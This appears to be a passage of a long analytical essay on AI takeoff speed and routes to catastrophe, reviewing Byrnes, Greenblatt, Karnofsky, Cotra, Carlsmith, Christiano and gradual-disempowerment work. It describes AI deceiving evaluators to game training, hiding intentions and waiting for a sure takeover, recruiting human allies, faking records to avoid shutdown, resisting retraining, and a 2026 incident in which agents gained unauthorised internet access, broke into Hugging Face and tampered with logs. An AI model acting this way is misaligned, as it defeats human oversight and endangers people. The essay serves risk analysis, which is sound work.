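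Hanson suggested instead that the change in the human brain let people accumulate culture, a gain that could happen only once. If so, language models already have much of the benefit, because they start by learning from a large part of everything people have written. Copies of an AI might still gain from sharing discoveries much faster than people can, but that would be a new kind of advantage, and the difference between humans and chimpanzees doesn't show how large it would be.

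The human example shows that a large jump is possible, but one case isn't enough to determine how often such jumps occur in the design of minds.

Yudkowsky also argued that a smooth rise in ability can have a sudden effect. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have good reason to wait, while one that was sure it could hide everything could act. Two hours of further development might separate the two. Similarly, the Chicago reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so. By this argument, people could be taken by surprise even if Christiano is right about the curve of capability.

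### Unused compute and data

An overhang can turn a modest discovery into a large jump in capability because the resources to exploit the discovery already exist. In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, an AI takes over other people's computers, but deep learning creates an overhang without the AI having to seize any. Training a network on a word takes about three times as much computation as processing that word with the finished network, because training also requires working backwards to find the adjustment for every weight.

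Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion words in three months. Over the next three months, the same chips could in principle process 45 trillion words. If an AI researcher processes 100,000 words a day, including its thinking, that capacity could support five million researchers. The real number would be lower, because writing text one word at a time uses chips less efficiently than training does. But a company that trains the first model able to do research would immediately have a large workforce.

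Whether this causes a jump depends on how good the previous model was. If last year's model was nearly as good, the company already had millions of slightly worse researchers on the same chips. One of DragonGod's reviewers pointed out that the new researchers also have to share those chips with the experiments and training runs they need. And leading companies already train on about as much compute as they can afford, so they have little idle compute. For these reasons DragonGod thought, without much confidence, that deep learning weakened the case for a compute overhang.

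A much more efficient learning method would make the overhang larger. One reader of an essay by Steven Byrnes, discussed below, put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. GPT-4, trained in 2022, used about 2 × 10²⁵, or nearly seventy times as many. With a method as efficient as the brain, the same computation would be enough for dozens of lifetimes of learning.

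A sudden jump could also come from learning more from existing data. People learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the text that language models need, so a method that learned as efficiently as a person and then read the whole internet might learn far more from it than today's models have. DragonGod found this more plausible than a compute overhang but did not expect the first human-level AI to have such a method. Early humans encountered little language, so human learning had to evolve to be efficient, whereas engineers with trillions of words have had less reason to make their methods efficient. That argument weakens as companies run short of new text and have more reason to use it efficiently.

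OpenAI may have had a small overhang of this kind in early 2026, if two years of accumulated ideas caused the sudden fall in its pretraining loss. Several companies have large data centres, however, so an overhang alone makes a takeoff sudden but not local. To get far ahead of the others, a project also has to keep the method secret or use it before they can catch up.

### Byrnes's brain in a box

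*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) is the fullest recent case for foom without self-improvement. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, does not think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects that someone will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the human brain's, and that superintelligence will follow with "shockingly little" compute, effort and time.

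His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning system, made of about 100 million repeating units, that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet humans have used it, unmodified, to invent farming, science and rockets. People can learn industrial design without anyone redesigning their brains, and he expects future AI to learn new fields the same way. He thinks the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

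This core could be simple even though nobody has found it. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, but they do happen. Nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time, and some mathematical proofs are elegant once known but very hard to discover.

He guesses that something like one gaming graphics card would be enough both to train the new algorithm to think at a human level and to run it at human speed. That would be a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. He also guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, this takes millions of person-years.

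The difference comes from how the systems learn. A language model acquires human knowledge by imitating human text, which makes it useful early but gives it no obvious way to go much further. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. Most of the work would be getting it to the level of a capable person. After that, its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn. Byrnes challenges people who expect a slow takeoff to name an obstacle that would hold such a system back for years after it had become impressive. If researchers did get stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the parts of the brain's method they were still missing.

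He therefore expects AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run might cross the whole gap in a week, before the developers had put any earlier version to use. Two years would be too slow to count as foom, if foom means a takeoff lasting hours to months, but it would still be much faster than most institutions can respond.

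In Byrnes's scenario, takeoff is fast because what Bostrom's formula calls recalcitrance is low, meaning that AI is easy to improve. People who expect language models to cause an intelligence explosion usually assume that AI gets steadily harder to improve, but that AI researchers increase the effort even faster. Byrnes's scenario doesn't require any increase in effort. AI would learn to do AI research partway through the takeoff, which would shorten it by "clipping off the end of it". Byrnes argues that the AI would already be good at everything else by then, so he thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized self-improvement.

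Byrnes also expects one system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even though tens of thousands of groups could afford to use the algorithm once it was known. He doubts that dividing the takeoff into stages would prevent this, because at least one stage would be large enough to overwhelm everything before it. If capability rises a millionfold in five stages, for example, at least one stage must be an increase of about sixteenfold or more. With a hundred stages, none would have to exceed 15%, but Byrnes considers anything that gradual implausible.

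### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt's main objection is that a worse version of an algorithm usually comes first. Before anyone has the full algorithm, someone will have part of it, and will probably combine that part with language models to get useful results sooner. The early versions will also be inefficient, so they will need huge clusters of chips to work well. He expects that more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence, someone with far more compute will train a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

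This answers Byrnes's question about the obstacle. A new approach might begin a thousand times less efficient than the brain and need years of work to catch up. Even if the core is simple, the work may be slow. Greenblatt notes that a thirty-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but that the research behind them took many years.

Another reader argued that because evolution works through small changes, each of which has to be useful, the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of innovations that help individually. If there are twenty, an AI with ten should already be interesting. A third reader offered the steam engine as a counterexample. Engineers developed it in useful stages, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might find that nothing worked until the last piece was in. Researchers who copy the brain might likewise have nothing that works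 until they have every piece, even though evolution built the brain in useful stages.

Byrnes replied that his claim concerns only the period after the new approach starts to do impressive things that language models can't. He argued that half a brain might do something, but language models would already be doing it better. He also doubted that imitation would help, because a person who automatically repeated whatever others said in the same situation would probably understand less as a result. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo.

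Byrnes's reply makes his claim easier to defend but somewhat less important. As language models improve, a new approach has to do more before it counts as impressive, so it is easier to believe that only thirty person-years of work would then separate it from superintelligence. But the world would already have very capable AI by then, making it less like the unprepared one Byrnes describes. Greenblatt similarly argued that the comparison with Go implies language models will automate a substantial share of human work before anything overtakes them.

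Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips, or their equivalent, would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks before a better-resourced group had built powerful AI. But he gave about a 10% chance to a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and 20% to a jump that large at some point before extremely capable superintelligence. He counted the huge investment in AI as evidence of about two to one for a more gradual takeoff, which would lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff from 90% to 82%.

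The person-year and compute figures on both sides are guesses. Greenblatt's have more historical support, since most technologies start out in poor versions. Byrnes's case depends on the brain being different from most technologies, and nobody understands the brain well enough to know whether it is.

### Byrnes's forecast and the results of 2026

Byrnes's view of language models is the part of his argument that events can already test. In 2025 he expected them to remain research aids, much like programming tools and search engines, and never to become autonomous researchers. By September 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and an OpenAI model was producing groundbreaking mathematics, which no programming tool or search engine does. That part of his forecast now looks wrong, although people still lead most of the research.

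These results don't refute Byrnes's larger claim, that language models will never be superintelligent. He has since stopped saying that they will plateau. He expects them to keep improving but to remain worse than people in some respects, especially in areas nobody has written about. The models' new proofs of old conjectures are some evidence against this, since nobody had written those proofs before. But a computer can check a proof, and Byrnes is thinking of more open-ended work, like the way mathematicians developed their subject over centuries without a computer to check their proofs.

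He doubts that language models can build up knowledge in this way, because a model that trains on its own conclusions also trains on its mistakes. Those mistakes lead to others, and the model gets worse in the long run. One reader replied that human knowledge also passes from one generation to the next. A million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, and the company could train a better successor on it. This could work if something outside the model, such as an experiment or a customer, catches enough mistakes. So far the evidence is good for fields with reliable checks and thin for the rest.

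Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaZero, also doubt that language models are enough. Transformer reports that each has raised more than $1 billion for a company pursuing another approach. LeCun's company is building systems that learn how the world works from video and other observations, and Silver's is building systems that learn from experience without imitating people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AI as general as human intelligence still requires one or two big ideas.

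### Three futures for deep learning

If language models continue to improve until they surpass people, the case for foom is weaker than it was for seed AI. Training takes months and costs a lot, several companies have similar capabilities, and the models become useful long before they can do everything. Foom would need either a threshold like the one Soares expects or a feedback loop in research strong enough to overcome these delays. Running many copies of a model could make either more abrupt. DragonGod's inference applies best to this scenario, where it supports a lower probability of foom but doesn't justify a confident forecast of a slow takeoff.

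If people replace language models with something much better, the premise of the inference no longer holds. The new system might be just as hard to read as today's networks, so it still might not edit its own mind. But DragonGod expected a slow takeoff largely because training is expensive, and the kind of brain-like AI Byrnes imagines could train a successor in a couple of weeks on cheap equipment. The case for foom would then depend on how much compute the new method needed at first.

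In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that a new approach will probably take over where language models stop working and continue progress at about the same rate, because companies won't risk a change while the old approach still works. He also thinks the new approach could come soon. By Lindy's law, a rule of thumb, if T years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the chance of another within t years is t/(T + t). Language models are nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years. This is a very rough guide, since it uses only the date of the last breakthrough.

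One of Alexander's own observations points towards a jump. Developers took five years to get from the transformer, the network design behind language models, to ChatGPT, and they spent most of that time scaling up. Now that they have done so, a new method could have enough compute for a brain-sized model almost at once. Progress would continue smoothly if the method used that compute only slightly better than language models do, but a method that used it a thousand times better would produce a sudden leap with the same data centres.

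AI might also discover the algorithm that replaces it. Byrnes doubted that language models would do this, but wasn't sure it mattered to him, because the dangerous part would come afterwards. His doubts are less convincing now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's research and AI has proved old conjectures. An algorithm for general intelligence is harder to check than a proof, but automated researchers could test many candidates on small networks.

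In that case, recursive self-improvement would matter even if the new method could reach superintelligence without further help from AI, because automated AI research would bring the discovery forward, perhaps by many years. The effects could then be sudden, since the chips needed to exploit the discovery would already exist. Automation would also make a local takeoff more likely, because the company whose AI made the discovery would have the chips and automated researchers to exploit it, and might keep it secret. But the discovery could still arrive as a long series of partial improvements, each making language models a little better, in which case there might be no jump.

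## Routes to catastrophe that do not need self-improvement

### Which comes first, danger or self-understanding?

DragonGod's claim that self-improvement would come too late to matter depends on AI becoming dangerous before it can understand its own mind. Soares and Bensinger also thought this could happen, and gave the example of an AI that understands nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understands itself.

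Neither post offers much evidence that dangerous abilities will come before self-improvement. DragonGod relied mostly on intuition and conceded that no law of technology guarantees this order. Soares and Bensinger thought that self-improvement might still come early, and that an AI changing itself would be even harder to understand and align.

Later developments fit the intuition. AI can now prove old conjectures, but none of the systems described earlier repaired a flaw in its own weights. Developers train models to do work that people will pay for, and nobody pays for a model to explain its own weights. But a system that can prove theorems can't necessarily end civilisation, so this is only indirect evidence about which ability comes first.

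There are also more ways for an AI to become dangerous than to understand itself. It might become a threat by hacking, designing pathogens, persuading people, or running enormous numbers of copies that do ordinary work. Suppose these four abilities and self-understanding are equally likely to arrive in any order. If any one of the four is enough for a catastrophe, the chance that a dangerous ability arrives before self-understanding is four in five. That chance falls to one in five if a catastrophe requires all four. The order therefore depends on how many of these abilities a catastrophe requires, which nobody knows.

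This argument applies only to seed-AI style self-improvement. Self-improvement in the wide sense includes the automation of AI research, which has already begun. Since no AI can yet overpower humanity, some self-improvement of this kind will almost certainly come before any catastrophe. To show that it is unnecessary, we need to describe a route to catastrophe that does not depend on it. The sudden arrival of brain-like AI, as Byrnes imagines it, would be one. Four others start from AI much like today's.

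### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a route that does not even need superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog, assumes an AI that can do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer. The danger comes from numbers, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for running one copy:

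10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

With the computing power that produced the AI, its developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The route then runs as follows:

1. A developer trains the AI and runs hundreds of millions of copies.
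2. Companies and governments put the copies to work throughout the economy, perhaps including robots and weapons.
3. The copies earn money, which pays for more computers and more copies.
4. Some copies gain control of servers that people can't easily switch off.
5. Together, the copies build or seize enough military equipment to overpower everyone else.

Self-improvement could enter at the third step. The copies might find ways to run on less computing power. More copies could then run and do more of this research. Karnofsky mentions this loop as an extra, after arguing that the starting population would already be a problem for civilisation. Even without the loop, the copies could increase their numbers by earning money to buy or rent hardware.

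But the size of the starting population does matter. The made-up figures used earlier to illustrate a compute overhang gave five million AI researchers, one-sixtieth of Karnofsky's estimate. Human workers would outnumber them by about a thousand to one. With so few copies at the start, this route depends much more on their number growing, and therefore on anything that speeds up that growth.

The most obvious objection is that people could turn the servers off. AIs no more capable than people should also make mistakes that people can catch. Karnofsky replies that the AIs could recruit human allies to rent property for them, or fake a company's records so that its servers appeared to be doing their assigned work. He compares them to a population on the edge of revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless attacks but fights quickly once it sees a chance of winning. Running only a few copies would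 not be safe either, because if spare computing power were plentiful, one escaped AI could rent servers, make money and copy itself.

Secrecy would be difficult at this scale. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance per year of acting too early, there would be about 300 incidents a year. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents but doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. That is plausible if the incidents are small. But the copies would also have to prepare for a war without any failure serious enough to reveal the plan, and people have good reason to look for such failures.

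The essay also assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and will cooperate to do it. Karnofsky uses this assumption to answer people who expect a balance of power between the AIs of different companies and countries. That balance might offer a lot of protection, but not if all the AIs side with one another. His separate essay on motives, Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, argues that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely unless people take specific countermeasures.

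### Training that rewards deception

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) gives the most detailed account of how such a motive could arise. In its scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex practises a wide variety of tasks, and people score most of the results.

Her argument assumes that Magma tries to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and that Magma's safety work aims only at good behaviour in everyday situations. She thinks it plausible that the training will keep working. She doesn't claim that the other two assumptions are true, but adopts them to find out what would happen without special precautions.

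Alex becomes good at planning and learns a lot about the world, including how its training works and what its evaluators like. The evaluators are sometimes wrong, and Alex then scores higher by telling them what they believe than by telling the truth. In one of Cotra's examples, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex scores higher by hiding its discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.

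Suppose that Alex can earn one point on each of 10,000 tasks, and that on 50 of them the evaluators reward a falsehood. An honest model scores 9,950. A model that does whatever earns points, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", scores 10,000. The two models behave identically on the other 9,950 tasks, so Magma sees a helpful model that appears honest, while its training favours the one that plays the training game. Correcting some of the 50 tasks narrows the gap, but even correcting all of them only makes the scores equal, so training still wouldn't favour the honest model.

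Magma then puts huge numbers of copies of Alex to work. They advance technology so quickly that people can no longer judge individual decisions and have to base scores on crude results such as profits. If Alex cares about its score, its best strategy is now to seize control of the scoring and stop anyone from taking it back. If training has given Alex some other goal, it can still pursue that goal better if no one can retrain it or shut it down.

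Punishing failed attempts might only make Alex more patient. Let H be what Alex expects to gain by continuing to obey, S what it gains from a successful takeover, and F what it gets if it fails. An attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is greater than

(H − F) / (S − F).

With the invented values H = 90, S = 100 and F = 0, Alex waits until its chance of success is above 90%. If Magma punishes failure more harshly, so that F = −900, Alex waits until its chance is above 99%. The punishment prevents a takeover only if Alex never gets a chance that good. Meanwhile, Magma sees fewer attempts and may conclude that it has solved the problem.

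Alex can learn to deceive people without self-improvement. Self-improvement begins after deployment, when copies of Alex design better chips, earn money for more hardware and do research on improving Alex itself. In Cotra's story, this feedback compresses decades of innovation into months and makes people lose track so quickly. Without it, people might still delegate more work than they can check, but they would do so more slowly and have more chances to notice. Alex would still have a motive to take over, but its success would be less certain. Cotra describes the takeoff in her story as more sudden than she expects, and thinks the main argument also applies to slower ones.

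Critics of this route can reply that training might produce an honest model anyway, perhaps because honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy for a network to learn. Cotra thinks it is risky to assume this, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist and yet happen to produce honesty even in cases where dishonesty scores higher. This is a good reason not to rely on honesty emerging without deliberate countermeasures. It does not show that such countermeasures would fail, and Cotra says that avoiding takeover may not be extremely difficult.

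It is also hard to tell which side the evidence supports. If models pass more and more safety tests, they may have become safer, or they may have become better at recognising what the tests reward. Cotra warns that both sides could cite the same results for years, and urges researchers to agree beforehand on which observations would be alarming.

### Power-seeking systems that companies deploy anyway

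*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. It considers AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The right-hand column adds where self-improvement could make a difference.

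| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Possible effect of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | Brings them sooner |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Little |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that will | 40% | Leaves less time for alignment research, but may help with it |
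| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Reduces the time for learning from smaller failures |
| This grows until nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% | Leaves less time to respond, and may widen one actor's lead |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He considered both figures imprecise, since low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%.

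Carlsmith's report distinguishes takeoffs that are fast, break with past trends, leave one actor far ahead, involve AI-driven feedback, or involve a single system improving itself. He assumes none of these and thinks serious risk can arise without them. Many AI systems of similar ability could compete and still leave people with no power. He compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, which have no say in the world's future even though no single person or institution rules the world.

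But his 5% covers every way in which the premises could come true, including futures with an intelligence explosion, so it is not an estimate of the risk without self-improvement. If people had more time to respond in a world without an explosion, and the probability of the fifth premise fell from 40% to 20% as a result, the total would be about 2.6%. The report shows that the argument does not need self-improvement, but it does not show how much of the risk would remain without it.

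People could interrupt this route by catching and correcting systems that misbehave. A laboratory might notice an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down. More serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws and treaties. Carlsmith gives examples of such restraint, including the decline of nuclear power in some countries after accidents and the decision not to clone people. He estimates a 60% chance that humanity keeps control even after $1 trillion of damage.

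Carlsmith also gives reasons why correction might fail. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that the developers can detect. More capable systems can better predict which attempts people will catch, so warnings may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. A careless company that deploys a dangerous but useful system also puts pressure on careful ones to do the same. He points to climate change, which is still getting worse even though a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

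Climate change shows that people can ignore a clear warning for decades. But a company that loses control of an AI might suffer the damage at once, and others could probably identify it as responsible, which would make action easier than it has been on climate. How well people correct course may depend mostly on whether early failures frighten them without being too large to survive.

### Losing influence without a takeover

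*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two outcomes that Christiano thought were more likely than what he considered the stereotype, a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. In the first, machine learning makes society better at achieving what it can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what people really want, such as fewer crimes. The result is a slow decline that he calls "going out with a whimper". In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown, or a "bang".

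Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further and argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human work. Wages equal about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army.

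The process begins when AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most jobs. Companies that keep human workers lose business to those that don't. Wages fall, people spend less, and strikes lose their power. Governments then get most of their revenue from AI companies instead of workers, so they can ignore their citizens, like oil states that don't depend on taxing their people. AI police and soldiers do not refuse orders, so protests are less of a threat to governments. People may remain comfortable while losing any say over the future. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford to live.

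*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the economic part of this process as a chain in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses, which leave people unable to pay for basic needs. Because no single system or event causes the harm, a safety team has no one thing to stop. The paper concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people have enough to live on.

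None of these steps requires AI to improve AI, though the route does require AI that can replace almost all human labour. Automated research might bring such AI sooner. But gradual disempowerment takes time, so very rapid self-improvement could lead to something more sudden first.

A slow decline also gives people time to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios because they show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He points out that they include feedback that reinforces the risk but none that opposes it. In reality, people who lose their jobs or their say in government form movements, demand laws and refuse to use the technology. Jedlička concludes that the scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described.

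Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't simply coordinate their way out of the problem, because a remedy in one part of society can weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, it solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens then rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens may also fall behind rivals that do not.

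This reply explains how resistance could fail, but not why it would fail everywhere and for good. Jedlička's criticism therefore lowers the probability of gradual disempowerment without ruling it out. He expects conflict to produce reversals and sudden changes, some of which could be dangerous in themselves, and he doesn't predict that resistance will win. Time is also less useful than it seems if people's bargaining power is shrinking, because they have the most power to change course at the beginning, when the harm is hardest to see.

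### The position of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares, who were once closely associated with recursive self-improvement, do not make it a premise of their 2025 book. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like current methods and knowledge, everyone will die. This argument would apply whether superintelligence came from self-improvement, a larger training run, or a better learning method.

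They expect death because developers can't rely on training to give a superintelligence the goals they intend, and one with other goals would have no reason to preserve the conditions people need to live. This reasoning applies whether people or AI systems built the superintelligence. They still expect AIs that can improve themselves to do so, which makes self-improvement likely in their view but not necessary. Soares wrote something close to this in 2022.

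Their near-certainty is harder to separate from the speed of takeoff. If AI stayed close to human ability for several years, people could study it, use it for safety research and perhaps stop. One commenter on *The problem*, an essay by MIRI, thought a takeover would be about three times less likely given three years of work with near-human AI. This is only one person's guess, but it shows how someone could agree that self-improvement is unnecessary for catastrophe and still think that a world without a sudden takeoff is much safer than the book's title suggests.

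### Christiano's warning of November 2026

In 2019, Christiano argued against the stereotype of a sudden takeover. In November 2026, he began a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By his definition of a takeover, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes, AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and making the decisions that people make now, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die during or soon after such a takeover.

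Christiano's reasons concern how companies train models. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also says that models can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

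Cotra described largely the same mechanism in 2022, but her story was about a future model, while Christiano was talking about existing ones. The two warnings are not independent, because Cotra names Christiano as the person who has most influenced her views on alignment.

He also described how AI might prevent people from correcting the problem by recruiting human allies and setting people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might be unable to tell whether the AI was dangerous or whether a government or company was abusing its power. This supports Karnofsky's point that being able to switch off servers is not enough if people disagree about whether to do it.

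Christiano's figures are personal judgements, which he gave as a private citizen although he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He put the risk of AI takeover at about 10% for the following year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026), and at close to 50% over three years if AI companies took no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). If both figures describe the same conditions, the risk rises from 10% in the first year to an average of about 25% in each of the next two, assuming no takeover has already happened.

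Unlike the mechanism, the timing of a catastrophe seems to depend on self-improvement. In an interview summarised in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He described how companies would train AIs during an intelligence explosion, and wanted them to pause algorithmic research until they could protect their models and secrets from theft. He also thought that no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

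Someone who expects the feedback loop in AI research to die out could therefore accept his account of how models learn to deceive their graders but reject his three-year deadline. The same training methods would still be dangerous if AI became capable enough more slowly.

### From a possible route to a likely one

Each of the four routes remains a coherent path to catastrophe without the steps in which AI improves AI. This refutes the claim that catastrophe requires self-improvement, however unlikely the routes are. Cotra's route loses the most without these steps, because her account of how people lose control relies on very fast research. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano made a similar point about his own list of risk factors, saying that one could cut almost everything in his talk and still be left with some risk.

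This refutation assumes that people could build sufficiently capable AI without much help from AI. That seems likely, since human researchers did most of the work that led to the models of 2026, but nobody can now test it cleanly because AI will contribute to every future model. If a catastrophe happens, people may disagree about whether it would have happened without that contribution.

A coherent path may still be improbable. Adding steps to a story can make it more convincing, even though each step is another chance for it to fail. Six steps that are each 90% likely have only a 53% chance of all happening. Among the writers behind the four routes, only Carlsmith estimated the probability of every step, and he arrived at 5% overall. But that figure covers only one kind of catastrophe, and the total risk is higher if there are several.

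How much higher the total risk is depends on how much the routes overlap. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a total risk of about 27%. If all three happened only in the same futures, the total would be 10%. Karnofsky's, Cotra's and Carlsmith's routes are closer to the second case, because all of them need AIs whose goals conflict with those of people. A reliable method of alignment would remove most of the risk from all three.

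Gradual disempowerment could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner wanted, because competition could still push people out of the economy and government. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

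## How faster self-improvement changes the risk

Catastrophe doesn't require self-improvement, but fast self-improvement could bring it sooner or make it more likely. If safety research, laws and defences all sped up as much as AI did, catastrophe could come sooner without becoming more likely. The risk increases when some of these safeguards fail to keep up with AI.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that much would fail to keep up with faster self-improvement. Its lead author works at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, and its co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They fear that AI will advance faster than society can adapt, that people will lose oversight of AI research, and that existing checks on power will stop working.

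### Delays that stay the same length

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all AI research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This assumes that the returns to research, r, stay between 1.2 and 1.9 and that no other bottleneck appears. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The evidence for those values of r is weak, and compute or training time could slow the process. But a tenfold speed-up still helps show what happens to delays that don't get shorter.

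Correcting a failure can take a long time. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months in chats with contractors, covering 133 million exchanges. Outside review also takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July.

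Rivals also lag behind the leader. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

| Delay | Length | Progress in that time at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon filters off | 11 months | About 9 years' worth |
| Outside review of the July models | Nearly 4 months | About 3 years' worth |
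| Upper range of the American lead | 6 to 12 months | 5 to 10 years' worth |

The last row assumes that the rivals also speed up but stay the same number of months behind. The gap would be smaller if they could copy discoveries faster than before, and larger if they could not automate research at all. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberattack. A rival that expected this might threaten or attack first, so the race could cause a war before anyone had superintelligence.

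One advantage of a wide gap between projects is that the leader could stop to fix its models without anyone overtaking it, though whether it would stop depends on who runs it. Stopping is hard when several companies are within a few months of one another.

Faster AI progress doesn't make institutions react faster. In cybersecurity, AI might speed up defence as much as attack, because both happen on computers. In biology, AI could help to design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Legal safeguards can take years to set up. The public may also learn about a model only after it has helped to build the next one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* points out that oversight must then happen, if at all, between an advance inside a company and its disclosure.

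### When AI does the safety work

Safety research may speed up too. If capabilities research becomes A times as fast and safety research B times as fast, each capabilities advance gets B/A times as much safety work as before. If both become 10 times as fast, that amount stays the same. If capabilities research becomes 10 times as fast but safety research only 3 times, it falls to 30% of what it was.

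There is some evidence that AI can raise B. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without supervision on ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models with them. For all ten, it found fixes that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable.

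But Anthropic also calls it enormously challenging to measure whether alignment research has succeeded. A benchmark can count known failures, but Cotra warned that a better score may not mean a safer model. Capabilities research has more targets that a computer can check. Automation will therefore probably raise A more than B, unless companies give safety research a larger share of their AI researchers and chips.

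The AIs doing the research might also be untrustworthy. Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors or escape the environments meant to contain them. Something similar to the second happened in 2026, when OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They weren't doing safety research, but a company that automates its research would rely on similar agents in its own systems.

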